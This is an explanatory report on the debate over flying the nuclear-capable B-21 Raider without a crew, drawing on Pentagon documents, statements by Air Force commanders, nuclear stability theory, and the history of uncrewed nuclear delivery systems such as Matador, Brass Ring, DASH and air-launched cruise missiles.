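# Optionally crewed bombers and the debate over uncrewed nuclear delivery

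## Nuclear bombers, missiles and drones: the background

An optionally crewed bomber can fly with or without people aboard. The US Air Force is developing one, the B-21 Raider, which will carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. According to *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Air Force officials have reportedly said that the B-21 could fly without a crew, although the Air Force is concentrating on flights with two pilots. This option raises the policy question of whether an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons should ever fly with nobody aboard.

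The main attraction of an uncrewed bomber is that it has no pilots to tire, so it can stay in the air for days, where it is harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a bomber parked at its base. The main objection is that nobody is aboard to switch systems off by hand if a radio link fails or an intruder gets into the software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), an analysis of automation in nuclear forces, sets out both considerations, and most of the later argument is about how much weight to give each.

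### The three legs of the US nuclear force

Since the early 1960s the United States has kept three kinds of long-range nuclear force, known together as the triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the triad arose because each military service wanted part of the arsenal, and the Pentagon only later adopted the argument that the three have complementary strengths.

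The Air Force deploys 400 Minuteman III missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, each with one warhead. The Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines that carry 20 Trident missiles apiece, and a Trident can hold several warheads. The nuclear bombers are the B-2 and some of the B-52s. The Air Force has 20 B-2s, and it had 46 nuclear B-52s in 2022, when the State Department last published a figure. The B-2 drops gravity bombs, and the B-52 launches cruise missiles. A third bomber, the B-1B, has carried only conventional weapons since its conversion in the 1990s.

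Official warhead counts understate how many nuclear weapons bombers can carry. Under New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry up to 20 bombs or missiles. In September 2022, the 43 deployed US bombers therefore accounted for 43 of the 1,420 US warheads counted under the treaty, but they could have carried several hundred.

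The usual case for keeping three legs is that each has its own strength. The U.S. Department of Defense's November 2020 fact sheet, *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad*, describes submarines as survivable, because an enemy can hardly find them at sea, and ICBMs as responsive, because they can reach their targets within minutes of an order. Bombers are the flexible leg, but they need hours to cover a distance that a ballistic missile covers in about thirty minutes.

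That slowness is useful. Commanders can load a bomber, place it on alert or send it to an ally's airfield in plain view, so that an adversary notices. In its fact sheet, the Defense Department emphasizes that aircraft, unlike the rest of the triad, can be recalled after launch, meaning that commanders can order them to turn back before they attack. This gives leaders more time to decide during a crisis. A bomber that returns can also fly again, unlike a missile, which can be used only once. Boeing delivered the last B-52 in 1962, and the Air Force intends to fly the type into the 2040s.

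### Launch platforms and delivery vehicles

Much confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues define a launch platform as the submarine, aircraft or ground launcher that takes a nuclear weapon to the point of release. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead from there to the target, and it is not expected to return. When a B-52 flies a nuclear mission, the aircraft is the platform and the cruise missile under its wing is the delivery vehicle. The Congressional Research Service, however, calls the bombers themselves delivery vehicles, so a reader moving between documents has to check which meaning applies.

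Nuclear weapons that can reach their targets without a crew have existed for decades. Once a Minuteman missile leaves its silo, its own guidance system keeps it on course, and no one can steer it or call it back. The current debate is about the platform, which, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, has historically had people in it.

Minuteman missiles sit in unstaffed silos, and their crews work in underground launch control centres some distance away. The silos are fixed in place, and five control centres monitor each squadron of 50 missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense states that any one of these centres will send commands to block a launch if it detects signs that the launch is unauthorised. An aircraft, by contrast, leaves its base, so people can control it only from the cockpit or by radio.

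A more important difference is that launching a ballistic missile is an attack, while launching a bomber is not, because commanders can send it on patrol, keep it there for hours and bring it back with its weapons still aboard. An uncrewed bomber on patrol would therefore be moving nuclear weapons with no person near them before anyone had decided to use them, which does not happen with an ICBM. Some missiles, however, could in principle circle after launch and wait for a strike order, so launching them need not be an attack either. Arms control treaties have had to define the boundary between missiles and aircraft in their own ways.

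### Deciding, controlling and being aboard

The phrase "human control of nuclear weapons" can mean that a person decides to use them, that a person flies the aircraft remotely, or that a person is aboard it. Each of these can occur without the other two. If a president orders a strike and a bomber with no crew or radio link follows a programmed route to the target, a human has made the decision, but nobody is flying the aircraft or sitting in it. If a computer issues the order and a pilot on the ground flies the empty bomber, a human controls the aircraft but has not decided to attack. If a computer issues the order and an autopilot flies a bomber with two people in the seats, those people are aboard but neither make the decision nor fly the aircraft.

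The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, with similar ones from India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the US government repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" arguably covers releasing the bomb, but a pilot at a ground station could do that. The American wording does not require a person in the aircraft, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definition among the nuclear powers that would settle the point.

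Under definitions the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and "on the loop" if the weapon can choose and attack targets without approval but the person can step in to stop it. Neither definition depends on where that person sits. Airmen sometimes use "in the loop" more literally. In 2016 the general then in charge of the bomber force said he wanted a "man in the loop", by which he meant a crew in the B-21. The diplomatic pledges do not go that far, so reading them in his sense would overstate what governments have promised.

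The decision to launch can also be partly automated. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which leaders would switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it could not reach the General Staff, it would wait for a set period and then transfer the authority to launch from the country's leaders to duty officers in a bunker, who would make the final choice. Accounts conflict on how automatic Perimeter was, and some deny that it ever entered service. It remains the best-known case of a state reportedly automating part of the decision itself, and that automation was unrelated to whether aircraft had crews.

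### Remotely piloted, autonomous, optionally crewed

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft flies it from elsewhere over a communications link. One example is the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011. Horowitz and colleagues cite the crash as a reminder that encrypted links and automatic return-to-base routines cannot guarantee control.

"Autonomous" is best understood as describing a task rather than a whole machine. An aircraft is autonomous in a task, such as holding a course or avoiding a radar, if it needs no human input while performing it. An airliner on autopilot is autonomous in this sense even with a full crew aboard. A person may supervise the system throughout, but Horowitz and colleagues call it full autonomy when nobody supervises for a time. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and most of it follows if-then rules that engineers wrote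 in advance. These rules work well in predictable conditions but often work badly in new ones.

An uncrewed bomber would probably combine remote piloting for some tasks with onboard automation for others. Making it fully automated, with no radio link, would close one route for hackers, but commanders could then no longer call it back, and that ability is much of what separates a bomber from a missile.

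An air force can decide before each flight whether to put a crew in an optionally crewed aircraft. It could send a B-21 on a conventional raid without a crew and put two pilots in the same aircraft for a nuclear mission. Building such a bomber therefore does not commit an air force to uncrewed nuclear flights, but it does remove one practical obstacle to them.

### Second strikes and stability

Analysts judge changes to nuclear forces largely by their effect on three conditions. The oldest is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, made it central to nuclear strategy, and bombers were his main worry. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that owning the bombers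 was not enough, because each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack, even if the ten stood at separate sites in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It has to survive the enemy's attack. Leaders have to be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the air defences and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. Taking the crew out of a bomber could allow longer flights, which might make the force harder to destroy, but getting an order through would depend wholly on a data link. Keeping bombers in the air was already a known way to protect them in 1958, but Wohlstetter thought that a continuous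 patrol by a third of the force would be extremely expensive. He noted that American bombers had averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four per cent of the time. RAND, the research institute where he worked, has judged that China now has a secure second-strike capability, meaning a force that can clear these hurdles.

First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first with nuclear weapons. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, measured it by comparing how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. A simplified version of this comparison shows why second-strike forces matter. Let F be the damage a state expects from retaliation if it attacks first, W the damage it expects if the enemy attacks first, and p the probability its leaders assign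 to an imminent enemy attack. The expected damage from waiting is p × W, so striking first looks better when F is less than p × W, or p is greater than F/W. If the enemy could retaliate in full whatever happened, F would be nearly as large as W, and only leaders who were almost certain of an attack would be tempted to strike first. If a first strike would catch most of the enemy's bombers on the ground and cut F to a quarter of W, leaders would be tempted whenever they put the probability of an attack above one in four.

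Real leaders do not reason so neatly, and the formula includes only damage. But it is consistent with the main finding of Kent and colleagues, that the types of weapons and the way a state bases them affect stability more than the total number does. By that reasoning, a bomber that could stay aloft for days would change the balance even if nobody built another warhead.

A confrontation has crisis stability if it creates little pressure to escalate, by choice or by mistake. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrower definition, limited to the incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other side is about to. The broader definition suits uncrewed aircraft better, since many of the worries about them concern accidents and misread signals. On either definition, first-strike stability is only a part of crisis stability. McDowell (2025), in *Stability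 by Any Other Name*, treats first-strike stability as the part concerned with the technical ability to retaliate. Acton calls it necessary but not sufficient, because panic, bad advice or a garbled message can push leaders towards war even when the balance of weapons gives them no reason to start one.

One of Acton's historical examples involves bombers. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, near enough to threaten bomber bases with very little warning. The United States raised the alert at five of the bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. This made the bombers harder to destroy, which favours first-strike stability. But Acton points out that such dispersal can also send an unintended escalatory signal and raise the probability of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

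## What the B-21 documents and Air Force leaders say about crews

The Pentagon asked for a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons and can also fly without a crew. Officials have usually discussed these two abilities separately, and most of those who considered combining them were doubtful or opposed. Their statements range in authority from an order by the defence secretary's office to an anonymous briefing for a magazine.

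### The uncrewed option before the B-21

The Pentagon's 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic survey of strategy and forces, called for a new long-range strike system by 2018. This brought the Air Force's plans forward by about 20 years (Murch, *The Next Generation Bomber*, 2008). The review also predicted that about 45 per cent of the long-range strike force would be uncrewed by around 2025. That year has passed, but the B-52, B-1B and B-2 all still fly with crews.

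Air Force planners were already using the phrase "optionally manned" in 2007. That year, Major General Jack Catton said in *Return of the Bomber*, a report from the Air Force Association, which campaigns for air power, that the aircraft would have a cockpit for a crew, but "in autonomous mode, you can fly it like a Predator". His description conflates autonomy with remote piloting, which is how a Predator drone flies. Later documents remain unclear, as some refer to remote piloting and others only to "unmanned" operation, which could mean either.

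The main attraction was endurance. B-2 crews had flown a 44-hour mission early in the Afghan war. One B-2 instructor told interviewers that the aircraft could fly for 50 hours without trouble, but that pilots had to practise coping with fatigue. Arthur Morrish of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, advocated the technology but still wanted a crew aboard for "critical flights like a combat bombing mission". He imagined the aircraft flying without one when it hauled cargo in peacetime.

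The Obama administration postponed the programme in 2009. According to *Air Force Next-Generation Bomber* (O'Rourke, 2009), it wanted to finish its reviews of defence and nuclear policy first, and it was negotiating an arms treaty with Russia. Over the following months, Pentagon officials disagreed about whether the bomber should carry a crew. *The Obama Bomber* (2010), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, saw three advantages in leaving the crew out: an enemy could not kill or capture them, the design would be simpler, and the aircraft could stay near its targets for days. Air Force officials leaned towards a crewed bomber because they worried that an enemy could break the radio link and that a pilot on the ground would know less about the aircraft's surroundings.

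The editorial also argued that without someone in the cockpit, the Pentagon would find it "virtually impossible" to put nuclear weapons on the bomber, because the danger of a mishap would be too great. It cited no test or rule in support, and the magazine belongs to the association that had campaigned for the bomber. But it did note that if nuclear bombers must have crews, they cannot stay airborne for days, so the nuclear mission would miss the main benefit of the uncrewed design.

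In early 2010, Gates told senators that his department was "still wrestling" with the choice, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Bomber Slips More to the Right*. On 6 January 2011, in his *Statement on department budget and efficiencies*, Gates (2011) announced a long-range, nuclear-capable bomber able to penetrate air defences, with "the option of being piloted remotely".

The context suggests that nuclear weapons and remote piloting were separate plans, although Gates mentioned them in consecutive sentences of that announcement. He went on to describe the bomber as a key part of the country's conventional deep-strike forces. That same month, Air Force Secretary Michael Donley said that the service would build in a nuclear capability without assuming an early nuclear mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Birthing the Bomber*. Gates had decided what kind of aircraft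 to develop but left open which missions it might fly without a crew.

### How much the requirement demands

By 2015 the option to fly without a crew was a formal requirement. The Pentagon's inspector general issued an audit of the programme on 8 September 2015, weeks before the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman to build the aircraft. Journalists obtained a heavily redacted copy two years later. *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*, from the defence news site TWZ, quotes one of the few legible requirements, that the bomber be "capable of manned and unmanned operations". BloombergQuint's *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog* (2017) also lists an option for uncrewed missions among the requirements in the audit.

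The audit includes a memo from the Office of the Secretary of Defense with a sentence that begins "I direct the Air Force" and specifies a bomber capable of both crewed and uncrewed operation. This carries more weight than any general's remark because it is an order from the service's civilian superiors. The order required the Air Force to acquire a bomber that could fly without a crew, but left it free never to fly the bomber that way. The legible passages do not connect uncrewed flight with nuclear weapons.

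It is also unclear how complete the B-21's ability to fly uncrewed must be when it enters service. The Air Force's fact sheet, which Defense-Aerospace quoted in *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* (2025), describes the aircraft as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", which is arguably a weaker claim than saying it can fly uncrewed. Just before the bomber's public unveiling in 2022, a source with direct knowledge of the programme told TWZ and other reporters that development was continuing with the option of integrating a pilotless capability. On this evidence, the first B-21s may have only the provisions engineers would need to add uncrewed flight later.

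The timetable published with the contract fits this reading. Gertler (2015), an aviation specialist at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in *Air Force Bomber Contract Awarded* that the first aircraft would have crews and that uncrewed operation might follow several years after the bomber entered service. Nuclear qualification would come about two years after entry into service. On that schedule, the B-21 would probably qualify for nuclear missions as a crewed aircraft before it flew without a crew.

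Air Force leaders had said for years that the first version of the B-21 would not be fully equipped for nuclear missions. But before the service awarded the contract, a spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first version would have all the necessary piping, wiring and structure and would be "nuclear-capable on day one". Certification would still take up to two years. The service would have to demonstrate that the aircraft worked and could carry the weapons, certify the technicians who load them, and provide proper storage at the base. An uncrewed mode would likewise need permission as well as equipment to carry nuclear weapons.

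### What commanders have said about nuclear missions

Lieutenant General James Kowalski led Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force, when Gates made his announcement. On 7 April 2011 he told congressional staff that the new bomber would be nuclear-capable and optionally manned, as Tasista reported in *Global Strike commander talks long-range strike*. He was describing the official programme, and he was much less enthusiastic when reporters later asked for his own view.

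Kowalski said he had not seen a good argument that a bomber on a global strike mission would gain "any significant advantage" from being uncrewed. He asked whether simulation and artificial intelligence were good enough to bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft back to an American base every time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in an undated item that he made these remarks at the Air Force Association's conference. *Global Strike Commander* (Meyer, 2011) records him speaking at that conference on 20 September 2011, so he probably made them that month.

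Kowalski's doubts were about missing evidence, so better evidence could presumably have changed his mind. He said he was "not particularly vested either way", and his question covered long-range strike in general. He did not set a separate rule for nuclear weapons. Defense Daily reported a similar argument from him, that uncrewed aircraft had shown their value in reconnaissance and as communications relays but were less proven in long-range bombing of defended territory.

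In remarks published in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*, Christopher Miller, a retired lieutenant general who had been in charge of Air Force plans, argued that a compelling case for flying the bomber without a crew would need something it could not do with people aboard. Sparing aircrew from danger was not enough, he said, because pilots had always accepted danger. His example of a task that would qualify was supporting ground troops for longer than a crew could stay awake. A nuclear patrol lasting several days would also qualify in principle, though Miller was talking about conventional war.

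The most careful official statement on uncrewed nuclear missions is in the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (17 February 2014), a plan for remotely piloted aircraft up to 2038. Its one-paragraph section on nuclear strike says that such missions "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then the Air Force might not consider uncrewed aircraft for them. *RPA Vector* also asks for ethical discussions and policy decisions "in the near term", so that the technology does not develop without guidance.

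This warning comes from a planning document, and its repeated "may" leaves the question open. The Air Force described the whole plan as visionary and said it could inform later purchasing decisions. Elsewhere in the plan, the planners mentioned "potential unmanned versions of long-range strike platforms" for conventional attack, so they did not object to uncrewed bombers as such.

Their discussion of optionally piloted aircraft shows how the two positions are compatible. They saw a use for an aircraft that can perform some but not all of its missions remotely, and they named "policy restrictions" as one reason a commander might be unable to use one of the two modes. A B-21 that flew conventional raids without a crew and nuclear missions with one would be an aircraft of this kind. The planners specified that an optionally piloted aircraft needs a cockpit and life support as well as the equipment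 for remote or partly autonomous flight, so only a bomber that never carries people can have the simpler design that Gates had hoped for.

Also in 2014, *Popular Science*'s *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* reported that a senior defence official, speaking on condition of anonymity, did not expect to see drones in the dynamic, contested airspace where a nuclear bomber might have to fly. He added that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to, apparently alluding to the drone that Iran had captured in 2011. The article closes by saying it is "safe to assume pilots will always be on board" for nuclear missions, but this is the journalist's inference, not Pentagon policy.

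In September 2016, on the day the Air Force named the bomber the Raider, General Robin Rand, who then led Global Strike Command, said, "We're planning on being manned." He added that, if pinned down, he very much liked having a man or woman in the loop, particularly because the aircraft would have a nuclear mission as well as a conventional one. He accepted that an uncrewed version remained possible. Randall Walden, who ran the office buying the bomber, went further, saying that uncrewed flight was a basic requirement and the question was when to introduce it.

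None of these statements is binding. Kowalski and Rand were describing their own views, and their successors could disagree. The 2014 plan is guidance, and the official in *Popular Science* spoke anonymously. But the statements broadly agree, and they came from people with different jobs over five years, so they are decent evidence of opinion inside the Air Force at the time, though weaker evidence about the 2030s.

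### One pilot or two

The Air Force recently overruled the commander of its bomber force on who should crew the B-21. On 15 August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then the head of Global Strike Command, told the Air Force secretary, the chief of staff and the head of US Strategic Command in a memo that the B-21 "will be crewed by one pilot and one weapon systems officer". The weapons officer runs the sensors, radios and weapons while the pilot flies. But Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff, called the memo a recommendation and "pre-decisional", and eleven months later the Air Force decided against Bussiere's proposed crew.

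Bussiere argued that the B-21's workload called for a specialist, because the aircraft will also gather intelligence, jam radars and help to manage battles. The larger crews of the B-1B and B-52 include both weapon systems officers and a second pilot, but the B-21's cockpit has two seats, so a specialist would displace a pilot. A second pilot matters on long missions because one can sleep while the other flies, as B-2 pilots can do on a cot. In June 2025, seven B-2s each spent about 37 hours in the air flying from Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear sites and back.

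Bussiere borrowed his scheme from the F-15E, a two-seat fighter whose weapon systems officers learn enough flying to bring the aircraft home if the pilot cannot. This training would help in an emergency, but it would help less with the routine problem of keeping one qualified pilot alert for a day and a half, unless the aircraft flew itself for much of the way.

His successor, General Stephen Davis, said in January 2026 that the discussion was still going on. He recalled that the Air Force had debated the same question over the B-2 and had chosen two pilots, partly because each aircraft cost so much and it was building so few. At first, B-2 pilots also needed experience as navigators or weapon systems officers. On 9 July 2026 the Air Force announced a similar plan for the B-21, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*. The bomber will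 have two pilots, and the service will retrain selected weapon systems officers and combat systems officers, who do related work, as B-21 pilots.

The U.S. Air Force gave its reasons briefly in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*. It said that after careful analysis of the aircraft's capabilities, its leaders had found that two pilots best suited the "mission profile". It added that it wanted to keep the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, and it referred to long missions in heavily defended areas. It did not mention nuclear weapons, uncrewed flight, or the policy decisions that the 2014 planners had wanted soon.

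This is a formal decision in force, so it has more authority than commanders' earlier statements about crews. But the choice was only between two ways of filling two seats, and neither side proposed leaving them empty. The decision does not cancel the requirement for uncrewed flight, and the Air Force could reverse the decision without a new law. Trevithick notes that even single-pilot flights may return.

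### What the public knows about the automation

Very little about the B-21's automation is public. TWZ took Bussiere's proposal as a strong hint that the bomber is already highly automated, perhaps with a "virtual co-pilot", since one pilot could hardly cope otherwise. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and the later choice of two pilots weakened it. Defense-Aerospace went further, citing unnamed industry sources who expected software that would combine data from many sensors and offer the crew a short list of options. The Air Force has confirmed that the B-21 has an open systems architecture, which makes new software easier to install but doesn't show how automated the aircraft is today.

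Other aircraft give some idea of what is possible. DARPA funded an automation kit called ALIAS, and in 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter using it taxied, took off, changed its route and landed with nobody aboard. Such automation can take a lot of work. Engineers on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with the wingspan of a large aircraft, had to write software routines for every contingency they could foresee in flight. One of its designers, Alfredo Ramirez, explained that somebody had to code whatever a pilot would do by the "seat of the pants". The Black Hawk flight, at an American army base, is weak evidence that automation could handle a nuclear bomber's mission, in which an opponent would try to create situations that nobody had foreseen.

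Automation that helps a crew, such as software that holds a route while one pilot sleeps, would also be useful on a flight without one. So a highly automated B-21 would not by itself show that the Air Force plans to remove the crew, but adding automation for the crew's benefit would still bring uncrewed flight closer.

In late 2025, TWZ considered fully uncrewed B-21 flights "very aspirational" but saw one good reason to want them. If an enemy shot down a crewed bomber deep inside its own territory, rescuers would have to enter defences that had just defeated one of the hardest aircraft in the world to hit. An uncrewed bomber would need no such rescue, but flying it would put a very expensive aircraft full of secret technology at risk with nobody aboard to look after it. Both considerations come from conventional raids such as the one on Iran. Losing a bomber with nuclear weapons aboard would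 be far more serious than losing its secrets.

### The programme in late 2026

The B-21 first flew in 2023 and released its first weapon in early November 2026. The Air Force announced the test on 13 November and said only that the weapon was conventional. Two of the six planned test aircraft were flying then, and the service hoped to declare the bomber operational in 2027. *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon* (Trevithick, 2026) described going from a first release to operational service within a year as an aggressive schedule.

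The first aircraft should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027, according to *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (Cook, 2026). The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s and to arm them with conventional weapons, B61-12 nuclear bombs and a new nuclear cruise missile. The B-21 has not yet been certified for nuclear missions. If certification takes the two years that officials estimated in 2015, a bomber that enters service in 2027 would be ready for those missions in about 2029. Gertler's "several years" for uncrewed operation would probably run into the 2030s. These dates are extrapolated from old estimates, and the programme has already slipped. Before the contract award, officials expected the first aircraft to be ready in 2024 and available for nuclear missions as early as 2026.

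### Does national policy require anyone aboard?

Even if Air Force preferences do not bind anyone, a rule might still come from the president or Congress. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its formal statement of nuclear policy, contained a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The government repeated that commitment in May 2026. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month later, Congress declared that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

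These texts are not equally binding. A president can replace a posture review, and the two leaders' affirmation included no way to check compliance. The 2024 act is a statute, but Congress wrote the passage as a statement of policy, not a ban.

The statements also differ in what they cover, though a remote pilot who released the bomb on a president's order would satisfy them all. The Lima statement would also allow a bomber to receive a valid order and carry out the attack without further human involvement, because it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commitments are harder to interpret because they also cover executing that decision. On a strict reading, they require a person to control the release of the weapon. But nobody can influence a Minuteman missile once its launch crew has fired it. If the crew's actions are enough to put a human in the loop, a defender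 of the autonomous bomber could say the same of the officers who transmit its attack order. A critic could reply that a bomber takes hours to arrive, and much can change on the way. The published wording does not settle which reading is correct.

The commitments to human control over nuclear use barely apply to an uncrewed bomber on patrol with nuclear weapons, because no one has yet decided to use the weapons. If the aircraft crashed or an intruder took over its controls, the government could lose control of a nuclear weapon without breaking any of those commitments.

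## Uncrewed nuclear weapons already built, and where a cruise missile becomes a drone

The US Air Force had a winged, uncrewed nuclear weapon in service before it had the B-52. Others followed, and one of them, a cruise missile, is now the only nuclear weapon the B-52 carries. An uncrewed B-21 would therefore have predecessors, but those that entered service flew one way, after someone had decided to attack. The few projects that came closer to an uncrewed bomber either ended early or probably never carried a nuclear weapon.

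### Pilotless bombers

In early 1946 the US Army Air Forces paid manufacturers to study guided missiles. Two of those studies led to the Matador and the Snark, according to *Missile Scrapbook*, a catalogue of minor and abandoned American missile projects. Both weapons had wings and a jet engine and flew much like aircraft. Controllers on the ground tracked the Matador by radar and steered it by radio towards targets several hundred kilometres away. It reached American units in West Germany in 1954. The Snark had intercontinental range and navigated by the stars, but the only unit to deploy it, the 702nd Strategic Missile Wing, was fully operational for only a few months in 1961.

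The Air Force at first classed the Matador and the Snark as bombers. In 1951 it designated them the B-61 and B-62, in the same series as the B-52, and it called the first Matador units "pilotless bomber" squadrons. (The B61-12 bomb planned for the B-21 is unrelated.) A few years later the Air Force gave both weapons missile designations, although they still flew in the same way. Unlike a bomber, neither weapon could return after an attack.

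*History of the Mk5 warhead* (1967), a declassified technical history, dates the approval of detailed studies of atomic warheads for missiles to January 1950. It has chapters on fitting the Mk 5 to two winged missiles, the Matador and the Navy's Regulus.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was trying to convert an existing bomber, the B-29, into an uncrewed nuclear bomber in a project called Banshee, which ran from 1946 to 1950. Two crewed B-29s would have followed up to 275 kilometres behind, steering the uncrewed aircraft by radio and helping it to navigate. It would have released its bomb in the ordinary way, unlike the American drones of 1944 and 1945, which dived onto their targets. Engineers tested some of the equipment in crewed B-29s, but no Banshee aircraft flew without a crew.

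The Air Force revived the idea for the hydrogen bomb. Trench Art's *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s*, which draws on declassified Air Force studies, dates the start of this second project, Brass Ring, to late 1949. Planners feared that a bomber might not escape the blast of its own weapon, so they proposed converting two B-47 jets into expendable uncrewed aircraft. They expected the bomb to be so heavy that the B-47 would need several refuellings on the way, which required a crew aboard. The crew would have bailed out over friendly territory after the last refuelling, leaving the aircraft to continue alone or under the control of a crewed B-47 nearby.

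Brass Ring is a precedent because the same aircraft would have flown part of a nuclear mission with a crew and part without one. But the reason for removing the crew was specific to the period: doubt that they could escape the blast of a hydrogen bomb. Further research showed that they could, and the Air Force cancelled the project in April 1953 without building an uncrewed B-47.

### A drone helicopter with a planned nuclear role

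In the early 1960s the US Navy put into service the QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter), a small drone that could drop its weapon and come back. It flew from destroyers too cramped for a full-size helicopter. Norman Polmar and Robert S. Norris describe how it worked in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weird Nukes of Yesteryear* (2010). An officer beside the flight deck flew the take-off and landing. For the rest of the mission, a second officer inside the ship guided the drone to the submarine's position and released the weapon. DASH had no sensors of its own, so he relied on the ship's radar and sonar.

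The usual weapon was a homing torpedo, but the Navy also planned a nuclear weapon, and accounts differ on which one. Polmar and Norris name the B57 depth bomb, with a yield of about five kilotons, and Smithsonian Magazine also describes a requirement for it. According to *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, the later QH-50D had the option of a different nuclear depth charge, the Mk 17, with a ten-kiloton warhead. Gyrodyne Helicopters' *The DASH WEAPON SYSTEM*, a history from the manufacturer's side, also names the Mk 17 and describes the officer inside the ship operating separate arming and release switches.

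The DASH drone had an option to carry nuclear depth charges, but that does not prove the Navy ever formally cleared it to do so. Polmar and Norris report that no ship is known to have carried the nuclear depth charges planned for DASH. They also call DASH the only uncrewed vehicle intended to carry a nuclear weapon, which overlooks Banshee and Brass Ring.

By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 DASH drones built, according to Gyrodyne Helicopters. That history cites the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, as attributing 80 per cent of losses to electronic failures on the ship or the drone and 10 per cent to controllers' mistakes. Enemy fire over Vietnam, where the Navy used some of the drones for reconnaissance, accounted for only 5 per cent. The control system had no backups, so a single failed component could bring the drone down. The drone also did not report its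 position or orientation to the controller. When crews added television cameras, they found that a drone could be responding correctly to every command while its controller had no idea where it was.

Polmar and Norris put more of the blame on Navy policy. Ship crews were reluctant to risk their drones on routine flights, and electronic interference kept the drones from flying near aircraft carriers in forward areas, so operators got little practice. Both explanations are plausible, and they reinforce each other. The loss rate is weak evidence about a modern bomber, which would have backup systems and would report its own position. But the lack of practice could recur if an air force bought uncrewed bombers and then hesitated to fly them.

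Soviet designers did the reverse, turning a nuclear missile design into a drone. In 1957 the Tupolev design bureau began work on the Tu-121, a supersonic uncrewed aircraft meant to carry a nuclear warhead up to 4,000 kilometres. The project ended in 1960, but according to *Tu-123*, the bureau based a reconnaissance drone of that name on the design, and the Soviet air force adopted it in May 1964. More recently, a later Tupolev drone, the Tu-141, became a cruise missile, as Aviation Week's *How A Soviet-Era Reconnaissance UAS Became A Cruise Missile* recounts. The same airframe can evidently serve as either, so its shape is a poor guide to whether it is a drone or a missile.

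### The cruise missile under the bomber's wing

The most important uncrewed nuclear aircraft in American service today is the AGM-86B, the air-launched cruise missile that the B-52 carries. *The Long-Range Standoff Weapon and the 2017 Nuclear Posture Review* (Lowther, 2017) covers its history. The Air Force fielded the AGM-86 in 1982 because the B-52 could no longer get through Soviet air defences, so the missile would have to fly through them alone. It was meant to last ten years. A stealthier replacement, the AGM-129, arrived in 1987 but proved too costly for what it offered, and the Air Force retired it in 2012 while keeping the older missile in service.

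Evans and Schwalbe point out in *The Long-Range Standoff Cruise Missile* (2018) that the B-52 depends entirely on the AGM-86 for its nuclear role and that the missile will reach the end of its life in about 2030. Its planned successor is the AGM-181, also called the Long-Range Standoff weapon. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that about 1,000 AGM-181s would cost $15 billion to $20 billion. Lowther expected the new missile to be stealthy and subsonic, with a range of perhaps 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres. Flying that far at an airliner's speed would take about three hours.

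American nuclear plans already include long flights by nuclear-armed aircraft with nobody aboard, in the form of cruise missiles. The crew of a B-52 never goes near the target, and the crew of a B-21 carrying the AGM-181 might not have to either. A supporter of uncrewed bombers can fairly ask why the aircraft that launches the missile needs a crew when the missile itself has none.

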